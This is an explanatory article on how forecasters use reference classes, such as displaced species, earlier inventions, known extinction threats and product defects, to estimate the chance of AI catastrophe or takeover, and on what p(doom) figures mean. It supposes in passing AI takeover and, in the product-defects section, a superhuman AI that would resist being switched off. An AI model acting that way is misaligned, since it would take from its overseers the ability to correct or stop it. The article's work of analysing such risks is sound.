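# Reference classes for AI risk and comparisons with other hazardous industries

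## What is a reference class, and what do AI risk percentages refer to?

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the case at hand. For example, when a 20-year-old applies for car insurance and the insurer has no record of her driving, it looks up other drivers of about her age and counts how many had an accident in a year. If 100 out of every 1,000 did, the base rate (how often the outcome occurred in the reference class) is 10%, and the insurer sets her premium based on that rate.

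People who estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe face a harder version of the insurer's problem. They have no earlier AI catastrophes on that scale to count, so they use other cases, such as extinct species, earlier inventions, nuclear plants and aircraft. How much they can learn from these cases depends partly on what reference classes can do in general and partly on what the resulting percentage refers to.

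### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasting from the record of similar cases is called the outside view, and forecasting from the details and causes of the case itself is called the inside view. An insurer would be taking the inside view if they rode with the 20-year-old driver to see how she brakes and whether she checks her mirrors.

The distinction comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) separated "singular" information, which concerns the particular case, from "distributional" information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. They argued that people rely mainly on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. One result is the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. Part of their explanation is that many unlikely mishaps can add up to a large risk of delay. A building goes up on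 time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. With ten independent mishaps at 5% apiece, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A planner who considers each mishap separately can miss this combined risk. The time similar buildings usually take already reflects it, including mishaps nobody thought of.

Kahneman made this mistake himself in the 1970s, when he led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the guesses centred on two years. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and that of the rest, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He had known this when he wrote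 down his own guess, which was as hopeful as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later, by which time the education ministry's enthusiasm had waned, and nobody ever used the book.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this instance a fluke and does not treat the story as proof. He claims only that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies. The forecaster starts from the base rate and adjusts it for what is known about the case. Kahneman and Tversky add that the less predictable the outcome, the closer the forecast should stay to the class average, however striking the details of the case.

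In 1993 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo took the idea into management research with *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, which traced over-optimistic business forecasts to the inside view. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes its later use in construction, through a three-step method that the British government adopted in 2004 for large transport projects. The planner picks a class of past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. The class for roads contained 172 completed projects, of which 40% had cost overruns of no more than 10% and 80% had overruns of no more than 32%. Consultants reviewing a planned tram line in Edinburgh applied the equivalent figures for rail. The promoters had budgeted about £320 million, which was a base cost of £255 million plus a quarter for contingencies and optimism.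 Based on past rail projects, they needed £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget.

Transport planners have many similar projects with known costs to compare against. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss unprecedented extreme outcomes, and that the right class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky went further and called many prediction problems "essentially unique". Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia. They thought an expert answering such questions could use only information about the particular case. People disagree about whether AI has comparable past cases, as transport projects do, or is essentially unique, like the search for a leukaemia cure.

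The terms have also changed in meaning. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that some writers use "outside view" to mean giving weight to the opinions of people who disagree, which is unrelated to base rates. It also notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, has proposed replacing both terms with clearer ones. Someone who claims to take the outside view on AI may therefore be relying on a count of past cases or only on the opinions of people who are less worried.

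### One case, many classes

Suppose the 20-year-old lives in a village. The insurer's files show that 10% of young drivers have an accident in a given year, and 3% of village drivers do. Both figures are correct and she belongs to both classes, so we can't determine her risk from these figures alone.

There is no good reason to average the two rates and put her risk at 6.5%. If villages are safe because the roads are empty, her risk may be near 3%. If young people speed on empty roads, it may be well above 10%. The insurer could look up drivers who are both young and from villages, but it may have only twelve of them, one of whom had an accident last year. That gives a rate of about 8%, but one more accident would have made it 17%, and one fewer would have made it zero.

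One case belongs to many classes, and each can give it a different probability. This is called the reference class problem. The logician John Venn described it in 1876, using the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. The man's chance of living to sixty-one depends on whether he is grouped with people who have tuberculosis or with Englishmen of his age. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named the problem. When two classes give different probabilities, he advised collecting more data on the cases that belong to both. Kahneman and Tversky described the same difficulty in predicting the sales of a new novel. The class of all novels is large but very mixed. The author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, but they are few, and the new one could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them.

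An insurer knows that age helps predict accidents and eye colour does not, because it has thousands of claims to check against and gets more every year. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has no such records, and so has to decide which similarities matter without being able to test the choice.

AI risk percentages are usually credences, which are people's degrees of belief stated as probabilities. A person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster is informally called their p(doom). If a p(doom) of 10% is only a measure of how strongly someone believes this, it may seem to need no reference class, and choosing one may seem to be a problem only for people who think probabilities are frequencies.

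The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this reply fails. He granted that the problem disappears if any degree of belief is allowed, provided that it fits with the person's other degrees of belief. But he calls such accounts "no-theory" theories, because they leave unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. Once we add that a reasonable credence must reflect the evidence, including the record of past cases, we have to say which record to use, which is the reference class problem again.

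Hájek thought that half of the reference class problem could be dissolved. On his view, probability is always the probability of one thing given another, so the driver can have a 10% risk given that she is young and a 3% risk given that she lives in a village, without contradiction. The insurer still has to choose which figure to use when setting her premium. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) follows Hájek and locates the difficulty in deciding which objective considerations should constrain a degree of belief.

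Some people who give figures for AI risk say openly that they have little basis for them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, has put the chance at 10% to 20%. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he also told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". An informed person's gut feeling may still reflect something about the actual risk, but other people can learn little from the number without the reasons behind it.

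### Estimating a risk and accepting it

The comparisons so far are ways of estimating how likely something is. People also use comparisons for a different purpose, to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

Flyvbjerg's 172 road projects show how often costs overrun and by how much, but not how much risk of an overrun a government should accept. A government that will accept a 50% risk adds 15% to a road's estimated cost, while one that will accept only 10% adds 45%. The British transport department typically accepted 20%, which meant adding 32%. An investor with a large portfolio might reasonably choose 50%, because savings on one project can pay for overruns on another, but a town building its only bypass can't offset an overrun that way.

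A comparison can be useful for estimating a risk but not for judging whether that risk is acceptable, or the reverse. Young drivers are a sensible class for estimating a young driver's risk, but their accident rate doesn't show that a 10% risk is acceptable. The crash record of airliners is nearly useless for predicting how often a company's driverless taxis will crash, because the machines and conditions are so different. Airline safety may still be an apt standard for the taxis, because in both cases a business carries paying passengers who cannot inspect or control the vehicle.

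The same holds for AI. Someone might treat the fate of extinct species as some guide to how likely humanity is to lose out to a more capable rival, but nobody would infer from those extinctions that the risk is acceptable. Conversely, showing that AI systems fail in quite different ways from nuclear reactors gives a reason not to estimate AI risk from reactor accidents, but it does not by itself show that AI companies should be free to run larger risks than reactor operators.

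### What the percentages refer to

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, lists "forecasting very different things while using the same words" among the common errors in predicting the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The criticism applies at least as well to forecasts of AI catastrophe.

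AI risk percentages refer to different outcomes. Axios notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so it can include futures in which nobody dies. For example, if AI systems left humanity safe and comfortable in the solar system but kept the rest of the reachable universe for themselves, that may well count as an existential catastrophe, though plenty of people would consider it a happy ending. When *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked readers for the mildest scenario they would count as doom, the early answers ranged widely.

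The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's p(doom) could defensibly be reported as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcome counts as doom. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out his estimates. He gives a 22% probability to an AI takeover and 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the building of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 of those 20 percentage points, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, account for the other 9. He gives 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years.

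Time spans differ too. Christiano's ten years begin when someone builds powerful AI. The AI researchers whose warnings Axios reported in September 2026 were speaking of the next decade. Ord's best-known figure, from his book *The Precipice*, is a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe this century, as 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* reports, and it covers all existential risks, not only AI. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year, and 10% over a century would be about 0.1% a year. Hardly anyone thinks that AI risk is constant from year to year, but the tenfold difference gives an idea of how much the meaning of "10%" depends on the time span.

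Finally, some figures are conditional on superhuman AI existing, and others are not. Multiplying a conditional figure by the chance that someone builds superhuman AI gives the unconditional chance that such AI causes a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superhuman AI by 2050, and a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe if they do. Her unconditional figure for a catastrophe from superhuman AI built by 2050 is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, or 10%. If she also thinks weaker AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody builds superhuman AI by then, she adds 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01 and gets 11%. The 2050 date applies to when superhuman AI is built, and the harm may come later. For example, a system built in 2049 may cause a catastrophe in the 2050s.

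Two people who both say "10%" can therefore hold very different views. One may be certain that superhuman AI is coming and think we have a 90% chance of surviving it. The other may think it has a 1 in 5 chance of arriving and that we would have a 50% chance of surviving if it did. Which figure matters depends on the decision. Someone taking out a thirty-year mortgage may want the unconditional one. A company deciding whether to build superhuman AI is deciding whether the condition comes true, so unless somebody else would build it anyway, the relevant figure is the forecaster's conditional 20% rather than her unconditional 10%.

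## Which past events have been used to estimate the risk, and what numbers do they give?

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collects six classes of past cases that people might compare with the arrival of superhuman AI: species displaced by a more capable one, known threats of human extinction, earlier inventions that looked dangerous, governments and corporations, existing AI systems, and defective products. He knew of no earlier attempt to do this and describes his own as rough. He uses most of the classes to estimate the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone, and some to estimate also how much of humanity's resources it would come to control.

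He gives a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070, with means of about 0.03% to 4% depending on the method of averaging. For control of resources, the range is 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% to 26%.

His figures are better read as conditional on superhuman AI existing. In his summary he writes of extinction "by 2070", but most of his calculations cover the first fifty years after someone builds superhuman AI. Those periods would coincide only if superhuman AI had arrived around 2020.

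Some critics hold that AI extinction has no reference class, as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues. It is still useful to see how each proposed class produces its number, because much of the disagreement comes from choices about what to count.

### Species displaced by a more capable one

Gorillas' survival now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and many people fear that humanity's survival could come to depend on AI in the same way. Freitas-Groff quantifies the comparison by asking what share of species died out when a more capable one appeared.

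His most alarming figures come from the spread of early humans. Half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) went extinct shortly after humans arrived. The losses were 62% to 80% in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where many animals had long lived alongside humans and their ancestors. If the comparison holds, AI that becomes superhuman in a few months is more dangerous than AI that takes decades.

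But humans may be an outlier. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven living species of great ape, so he also divides the human figure by eight, which turns 50% into about 6%. Dividing by all 450 or so primate species gives 0.1%. He also considers mammals that people have introduced to islands, where each new predator raised a native bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points and each new herbivore didn't raise it.

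The division may not make sense, because it treats the appearance of a new lemur as the same kind of event as the appearance of humans, and the worry about AI is that it would be a much bigger step. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled what happened to them. This could mean that greater intelligence is usually harmless to other species, or that it is harmless up to some threshold, which humans crossed and superhuman AI would cross too.

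Early humans took thousands of years to do their damage, so he has to estimate how much of it a superhuman AI would do in fifty years. If AI changes the world no faster than early humans did, it would do almost none of that damage in that time. If the pace depends on the amount of computation performed, fifty years is enough for all of it. He gives weight to both assumptions and reports a class average of 6.69% in his summary but 8.24% in his detailed section.

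Choosing different victims would have changed the result more than any of these adjustments. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* evaluated 29,400 vertebrate species and reports that about 543 are known to have disappeared since 1900, a little under 2%. That is far above the natural rate of about nine extinctions in 150 years, but far below 50%.

It is unclear whether humanity is more like the mammoth or the average vertebrate. Humans are large and breed slowly, as the megafauna did. But *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists a large range, a large population and a varied diet among the traits that protect a species, all of which humans have. Other human species might be a closer match than either, since they competed with *Homo sapiens* for the same food and land. Of roughly 18 species in the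 genus, ours may have wiped out one, the Neanderthals, which would be a rate of about 6%. However, the evidence is thin, and climate change may have caused most of the losses.

One argument for using the species class is that the main arguments about AI risk are general claims about intelligence. If capable agents tend to seize resources whatever their ultimate aims, then capable animals should do it too, and we can check whether they did. One objection is that humans killed other species by hunting them and spreading disease, whereas an AI would not need to hunt for food. Freitas-Groff replies that these are all ways of using an environment without regard for whoever else lives there, which is also what people fear from AI. He has no firm view on whether the class overstates or understates the risk. It could overstate it because people get to design AI, whereas mammoths had no hand in designing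 humans, but it could also understate it because an AI might improve its own intelligence, which early humans could not do.

### Known threats to humanity

For his second class, Freitas-Groff collected threats to human survival whose probability researchers have estimated from some kind of data, including asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war, climate change and biological weapons. The average chance that one of these kills everyone within fifty years is about 0.005%, or 1 in 18,500.

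Bioterrorism has the highest figure in the class, at 0.056%. Most biological attacks kill few people or none, and deadlier ones are rarer. Researchers fitted a curve to this pattern and extended it to an attack that kills 8 billion people. No attack has come near that size, so the figure depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the data.

The class gives a low base rate partly because Freitas-Groff excluded threats for which there is only expert judgment. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report that Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century. The bioterrorism figure is about 0.1% over the same period, roughly thirty times lower. Including judgments like Ord's would give a much higher base rate, but that rate would no longer come from a record of past events.

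Most familiar threats look less capable of causing human extinction the more closely people study them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins put the chance of an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hitting Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000, and some scholars think groups of people would survive even one ten kilometres wide. Volcanologists doubt a single eruption could kill everyone. One team estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, but billions would survive. To cause extinction, a disaster has to reach islanders, submarine crews and remote herders as well as city dwellers.

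This is one reason to start from a low number for AI as well. Another is that the case for AI extinction consists mostly of arguments, as the case for many other threats did before anyone had data on them. But a superhuman AI trying to get rid of people might go after survivors such as the herders, which an asteroid can't do, so Freitas-Groff expects this class to understate the risk.

Historical records can be used to estimate the risk of disasters that fall short of extinction. Since 1500, eleven wars, famines and epidemics have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Disasters that kill 10% occur at a rate of about 0.2% a year, which gives a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years. Older records are incomplete, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

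In this range, a disaster ten times as deadly is ten times as rare. The pattern can't extend to disasters that kill 100% of humanity. It would put their rate at 0.02% a year, or 1% in fifty years, and humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years at that rate would have been e^−40, or less than 1 in 100 million billion. The pattern also fails for smaller disasters. Those killing 0.1% of humanity happen at a rate of about 8% a year, not the 20% it would predict.

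The record of disasters is mixed evidence about the risk from AI. New technology on its own caused none of the eleven disasters, which is a reason to doubt that AI will cause the next one. But the worst disasters came from things that multiply by themselves, such as plague, or from large groups of people acting together, as in wars. AI systems can copy themselves and work together in large numbers, so they resemble these causes more than most inventions do.

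### How long humanity has survived

Another way to get a number is to count years instead of disasters. *Homo sapiens* has been around for at least 200,000 years without going extinct, so the yearly risk from natural causes can't have been very high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turn this into a bound. If the chance of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is

e^(−μt).

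At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years, so they regard higher rates as almost ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, so they think the rate is probably below that, but are less certain. Using the record of the genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old, lowers this second ceiling to 1 in 870,000 a year.

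Humanity's long survival can be a misleading guide to its risk of extinction, because only survivors can examine their own record. Similarly, every parachutist you can interview has had a parachute that opened, so you might conclude from interviews that parachutes never fail. If it takes a species a long time to develop science, any species able to study its past will have a long one, however dangerous the world is. Perhaps thousands of species like ours arose on other planets and nearly all of them died young.

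Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that this bias is smaller than it sounds, unless science takes a long time to develop and that time is about the same for every species. In their example, the extinction risk is 1 in 1,000 a year and a species needs a million years on average to develop science. Almost every species dies out first. The few that survive long enough developed science unusually fast, so they look back on about 1,000 years of survival rather than humanity's 200,000. A long record is therefore still evidence of a low risk. In their simplest model, the bias weakens the bounds by less than a factor of two.

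The argument fails if every species needs, say, 195,000 years before it can do science, because then any species able to study its own survival would have a long record, however high its risk of extinction. The paper argues that this is implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while similar behaviour became widespread in Europe only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing seems to vary a lot. The paper also checks the bound against data less affected by this bias. Typical mammal species go extinct at rates well below 1 in 14,000 a year, and mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years.

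Using the 1 in 87,000 annual bound as a base rate for AI would give a risk of 0.06% over fifty years, which is a poor estimate because none of the 200,000 years behind the bound included superhuman AI. Humanity's survival through those years suggests that the hazards it faced then were fairly unlikely to cause extinction, but it is almost no evidence about the risk from a new hazard.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make the same point about nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If he was right, and only one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound for all natural causes. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins add a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that, even for natural threats, the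 bound leaves out the fragility of modern civilisation. A volcanic winter that hunter-gatherers could survive might be far worse for people who depend on global supply chains for food.

### Earlier inventions that looked dangerous

Superhuman AI would be an invention, and people have feared inventions before. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out the ones for which he could describe how they might have caused something like extinction. None of them did, so the observed rate is zero.

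*Red teaming existential risk from AI* points out that the base rate for human extinction is zero and concludes that estimates of the threat from technology should start from zero. Taken literally, this rule fails because evidence can't change a probability of exactly zero. It would also have put the chance of a nuclear power plant accident at zero until the first one happened.

A standard fix is to combine the record with a prior, an assumption about the unknown rate made before looking at the data. Freitas-Groff uses the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which in effect starts the tally with half an extinction and half a survival already on it. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one kills everyone is

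0.5 / (n + 1).

The estimate now depends on n. If he counts individual inventions, n is about 81 and the estimate is 0.5/82, or 0.6%. If he counts only distinct categories of invention, n is about 9 and the estimate is 5%. He also estimates how many past technologies he would have found threatening at the time, based on the share of today's emerging technologies that attract plausible claims of extinction risk. That gives an n of about 7 and an estimate of 6%.

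There is no correct count of past inventions. For example, the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb could be two inventions, since the second was far more powerful and people feared it separately, or one, since both threaten us with nuclear war. Adding bombers and ballistic missiles can bring the count to four. Each extra entry makes the next invention look safer, although the history is the same.

The choice of prior affects the estimate even more. The table shows the estimate for the next invention under the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a uniform prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, and a sceptical prior with an average risk of 1%.

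| Threatening inventions so far, none causing extinction | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Sceptical, Beta(0.01, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 7 | 6.3% | 11% | 0.13% |
| 9 | 5% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 81 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.012% |

The largest and smallest figures in the last three rows differ by a factor of about 900, though all of them fit the same history. Because that history contains no extinctions, the numerator of each estimate comes entirely from the prior. The Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior starts, in the top row, by giving the first threatening invention an even chance of killing everyone. Few people would have thought any actual invention that dangerous, so Freitas-Groff suggests that his estimates from this class may work better as an upper bound.

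If each of 81 inventions had carried a 5.5% risk, we would have had a 1% chance of surviving them all, so the average risk was probably lower than 5.5%. A count of seven is much less informative, because we would have had about a 1% chance of surviving all seven even if the risk had been 48% each time. Survivorship bias also affects these counts, since nobody would be left to add an invention that killed everyone to the list.

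### Predictions of doom that failed

Sceptics of AI risk often appeal to a related class, predicted disasters that did not happen. For half a century people warned that population growth might cause civilisation to collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that researchers increasingly expect the world's population to peak and start falling within this century. Others worried that particle colliders might create strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter, or a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The collider at Brookhaven in New York State, which prompted much of the concern, ran for years without incident.

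These cases are hard to group together because people made very different claims about them. Risk analysts estimated the chance of catastrophe from the Brookhaven collider at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50 million, and nothing happened, as they expected. They reasoned partly that cosmic rays collide at much higher energies all the time and the universe is still here. There is no similar natural experiment for superhuman AI. Kennedy's odds of nuclear war in 1962 were much higher. An event with a one in three chance fails to happen two times out of three, so the absence of a nuclear war is only weak evidence that he was wrong.

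Suppose twenty people each warned of a different disaster and none of the disasters happened. If each person had put the risk at 50%, the probability of this outcome would be about one in a million, and we should conclude that such people exaggerate. If each had put it at 1%, the probability would be 82%, and we should conclude very little. Past false alarms are therefore a good reason to distrust someone who says AI will almost certainly kill us, but a poor reason to dismiss someone who puts the risk at 1% or 2%.

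Warnings can also look false because people acted on them. The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in the 1980s and has about 12,500 now. If fear of nuclear war contributed to those cuts, some of the people who seemed too gloomy at the time may have helped make the war they warned about less likely.

### Governments and corporations

Governments and large companies can do things no individual could, such as design an airliner or run a tax system, so in a loose sense superhuman agents already exist. Freitas-Groff asks how much they have taken over. Government spending in the United States equals 44% of the economy. Governments employ 18% of workers across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Corporations hold 54% of the world's assets by one measure, and 99.9% of people are citizens of some state. He averages such measures and gets 40%. He halves this figure for the first ten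 or fifty years because AI might take as long as states and firms did to gain its position.

This class provides no estimate of extinction risk. Freitas-Groff looked for comparable cases and considered the projection that 90% of minority languages will die out, and the fall in the share of Americans who are self-employed, from nearly all before the Industrial Revolution to about 10%. He left both out because they mostly show people being absorbed into larger groups, not dying.

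This class is a natural place to look for signs of a takeover because it contains real examples of powerful agents that grew up among ordinary people. But these agents, governments and companies, are made of people. When a government collects a tenth of someone's wages and uses it to pay her mother a pension, it's unclear in what sense it has taken the money from humanity. Even if 99.9% of people are citizens of a state, states don't necessarily control 99.9% of anything. An AI system might not include any people, so humanity might lose the resources it gained in a way that it doesn't lose tax revenue.

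### Existing AI systems and defective products

One way to estimate the risk from future AI is to look at the harm AI has already done. In a public database of AI incidents going back to 1982, Freitas-Groff found at most a few dozen in which an AI system killed people, and he thinks a reasonable count is below ten.

He extrapolated from there to 8 billion deaths by fitting several statistical distributions to the data, and the results differ widely. Under a normal distribution, which makes extreme values very rare, the chance of an incident that kills everyone is zero. Under a Pareto distribution, which makes them much more likely, the highest estimate is about 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the distributions passed a test of fit, and Freitas-Groff himself considers the class uninformative about extinction. The data also stop in early 2023, so they don't cover the more autonomous systems that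 companies have built since.

He did draw the useful lesson that small independent risks add up across AI systems, as they do across the mishaps that can delay a building. If each of a thousand systems had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. When he treated every company, patent or publication as a separate source of risk, his estimates rose by a factor of 10 to 100. Real systems wouldn't fail independently, since many share the same designs, but a forecaster still has to decide whether the risk comes from the invention of superhuman AI or from each copy that somebody runs.

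AI systems are also products, and companies often sell faulty products. In the United States, about 25% of cars on the road are subject to a recall notice, and over half of car models are recalled within fifty years. Regulators or manufacturers withdraw 1.35% of new drugs for safety reasons, but 32% have some safety problem after approval. Producers recall about 0.02% of meat by weight. If we count customer deaths instead of recalls, the figures fall to less than one in a million.

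Data on car recalls are plentiful, but the estimate depends almost entirely on how serious a defect must be to count. Recall rates reflect both danger and caution, because a country that cares more about safety will recall more cars. The most important difference is that a manufacturer can recall a car with bad brakes and fix it, while people who fear superhuman AI usually worry about a system that would resist being switched off. Freitas-Groff gives this class little weight, and includes it only because some people may think that any serious defect in a superhuman AI would be catastrophic.

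### Turning the classes into one number

The table gives Freitas-Groff's fifty-year extinction estimates by class. It omits governments and corporations because he uses them only to estimate control of resources.

| Class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known threats | 0 | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
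| Earlier inventions | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Existing AI | 0 | 0.10% | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | 0.00000002% | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |

He gives most weight to species, then to known threats, and much less to the rest. His weighted arithmetic mean is 3.75% and his weighted geometric mean is 0.032%, which he rounds to 4% and 0.03%.

An arithmetic mean is an ordinary average, and large values dominate it. The average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%. A geometric mean multiplies the values and takes a root, so very small values pull it down sharply. For the same two numbers it is about 0.1%. (Freitas-Groff averages odds instead of probabilities, which makes almost no difference when the numbers are this small. He also replaces zeros with the next-lowest value, since a single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero.)

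The weights affect the estimate much less than the type of mean does. Giving all five classes equal weight would produce an arithmetic mean of 2.6% and a geometric mean of 0.09%, not very far from his results. Switching from one type of mean to the other changes his estimate by a factor of more than 100.

Whether to use the arithmetic or the geometric mean depends on what we take the classes to be. Suppose you think one of two classes is the correct guide to AI, but you have no idea which. If one implies a 10% risk and the other 0.001%, your overall risk is about 5%, the arithmetic mean, because there is a 50% chance that you face the 10% risk. The geometric mean makes more sense if each class is a noisy measurement of the same underlying risk and could be too high or too low by a large factor. The first description seems closer to the truth here, because people who argue about mammoths and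 asteroids are disagreeing about which comparison applies. That favours the higher end of his means, but only if we take the high-risk classes seriously.

Freitas-Groff gives an overall range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, but he doesn't derive either end from the table. He concludes that risks in the single digits or low double digits of percent fit the reference classes well, while a much higher figure requires choosing a very particular class. Of the individual cases he considers as rates of extinction, only the megafauna case gives a risk of around half or more.

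The figures for control of resources are less reliable. For the first fifty years, the arithmetic mean is 16% and the geometric mean is 26%. But the geometric mean is only 0.8% for the first ten years and 3% for the share that AI eventually controls. An AI that held 26% of resources after fifty years would have to lose most of them to end up with 3%, so the 26% is probably a spreadsheet error. One input to the 26% also looks wrong. His estimates of AI's share of the economy after fifty years run from 34% to 69%, but he gives their average as 30.5%.

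The 16% also averages different kinds of quantity. For species and governments he estimates a share of resources, while for inventions he estimates the probability that a major invention transforms the world. The result therefore should not be read as a 16% chance that AI takes over. AI systems that ran a sixth of the economy and did exactly as people told them would count towards the figure just as much as systems that had seized that share by force.

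## Is any of these reference classes the right one?

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction range from zero to 67%, depending on which past cases he counts. Anyone who uses them has to decide which cases AI resembles, and some people think AI doesn't resemble any of them closely enough to justify a number.

### The case that no class fits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that there is never one correct reference class, and that a unique event can in principle have a probability. But they object that AI extinction is too unlike anything on record. Past cases are a good guide to a new one when similar processes produce them, as with coin tosses. For car accidents, choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate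 by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political upheavals are harder to match with earlier events, and AI extinction is harder still.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main uncertainties are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and whether people would lose control of it. They think animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about either. They may be right about the first, but that mostly doesn't affect Freitas-Groff's figures, which are conditional on superhuman AI existing. Their claim about the second is more debatable, because what happened to animals when humans arrived is at least some evidence about what can happen when a more capable agent arrives, though it's hard to know how much.

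Forecasters can manage without a close match if they have a good theory. Nobody has watched a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computation human-level AI will need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain does. Even if they are right, their estimate helps predict when such AI will arrive, not whether people can control it.

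Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion applies only to public policy. They don't mind academics forecasting AI extinction, or companies using the forecasts. But a government that stops people from openly releasing AI models burdens people who may reasonably reject the forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the government owes those people a better justification than a guess.

They also put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, and so leave aside the reasons estimates might be too low. One reader objected that the same uncertainty should undermine the essay's own claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. This seems right, because if the record can't support a figure of 10%, it can't support one in a million either. A company deciding whether to train a more powerful model also can't wait for a good reference class, because by going ahead it treats the risk as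 low enough.

### Choosing a class for an event that looks unique

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, thinks past cases can help forecast even events that have no direct precedent. In a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, he discusses a possible Greek exit from the euro in 2015, when no country had ever left it. A forecaster could have treated the exit as a failed negotiation, a country's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. Tetlock thinks the same approach works for the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these are about as unusual as political events get, but are still far more ordinary than extinction from AI.

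Another problem is that people can pick whichever class gives the answer they want. One person says that AI is an invention, and no invention has killed everyone. Another says that AI is a more capable species, and the last such species, humans, killed off half the megafauna. Neither has given the other a reason to switch classes. Critics call this "reference class tennis".

Tournament forecasters also have to choose between reference classes. Someone asked about a Greek exit has at least three classes and no rule for choosing between them. The best forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments still did well, so having to pick a class by judgment doesn't in itself prevent good forecasting. But their questions resolved soon enough to be scored, and nobody has ever scored a forecast of human extinction, so their results don't show whether their skill carries over to AI.

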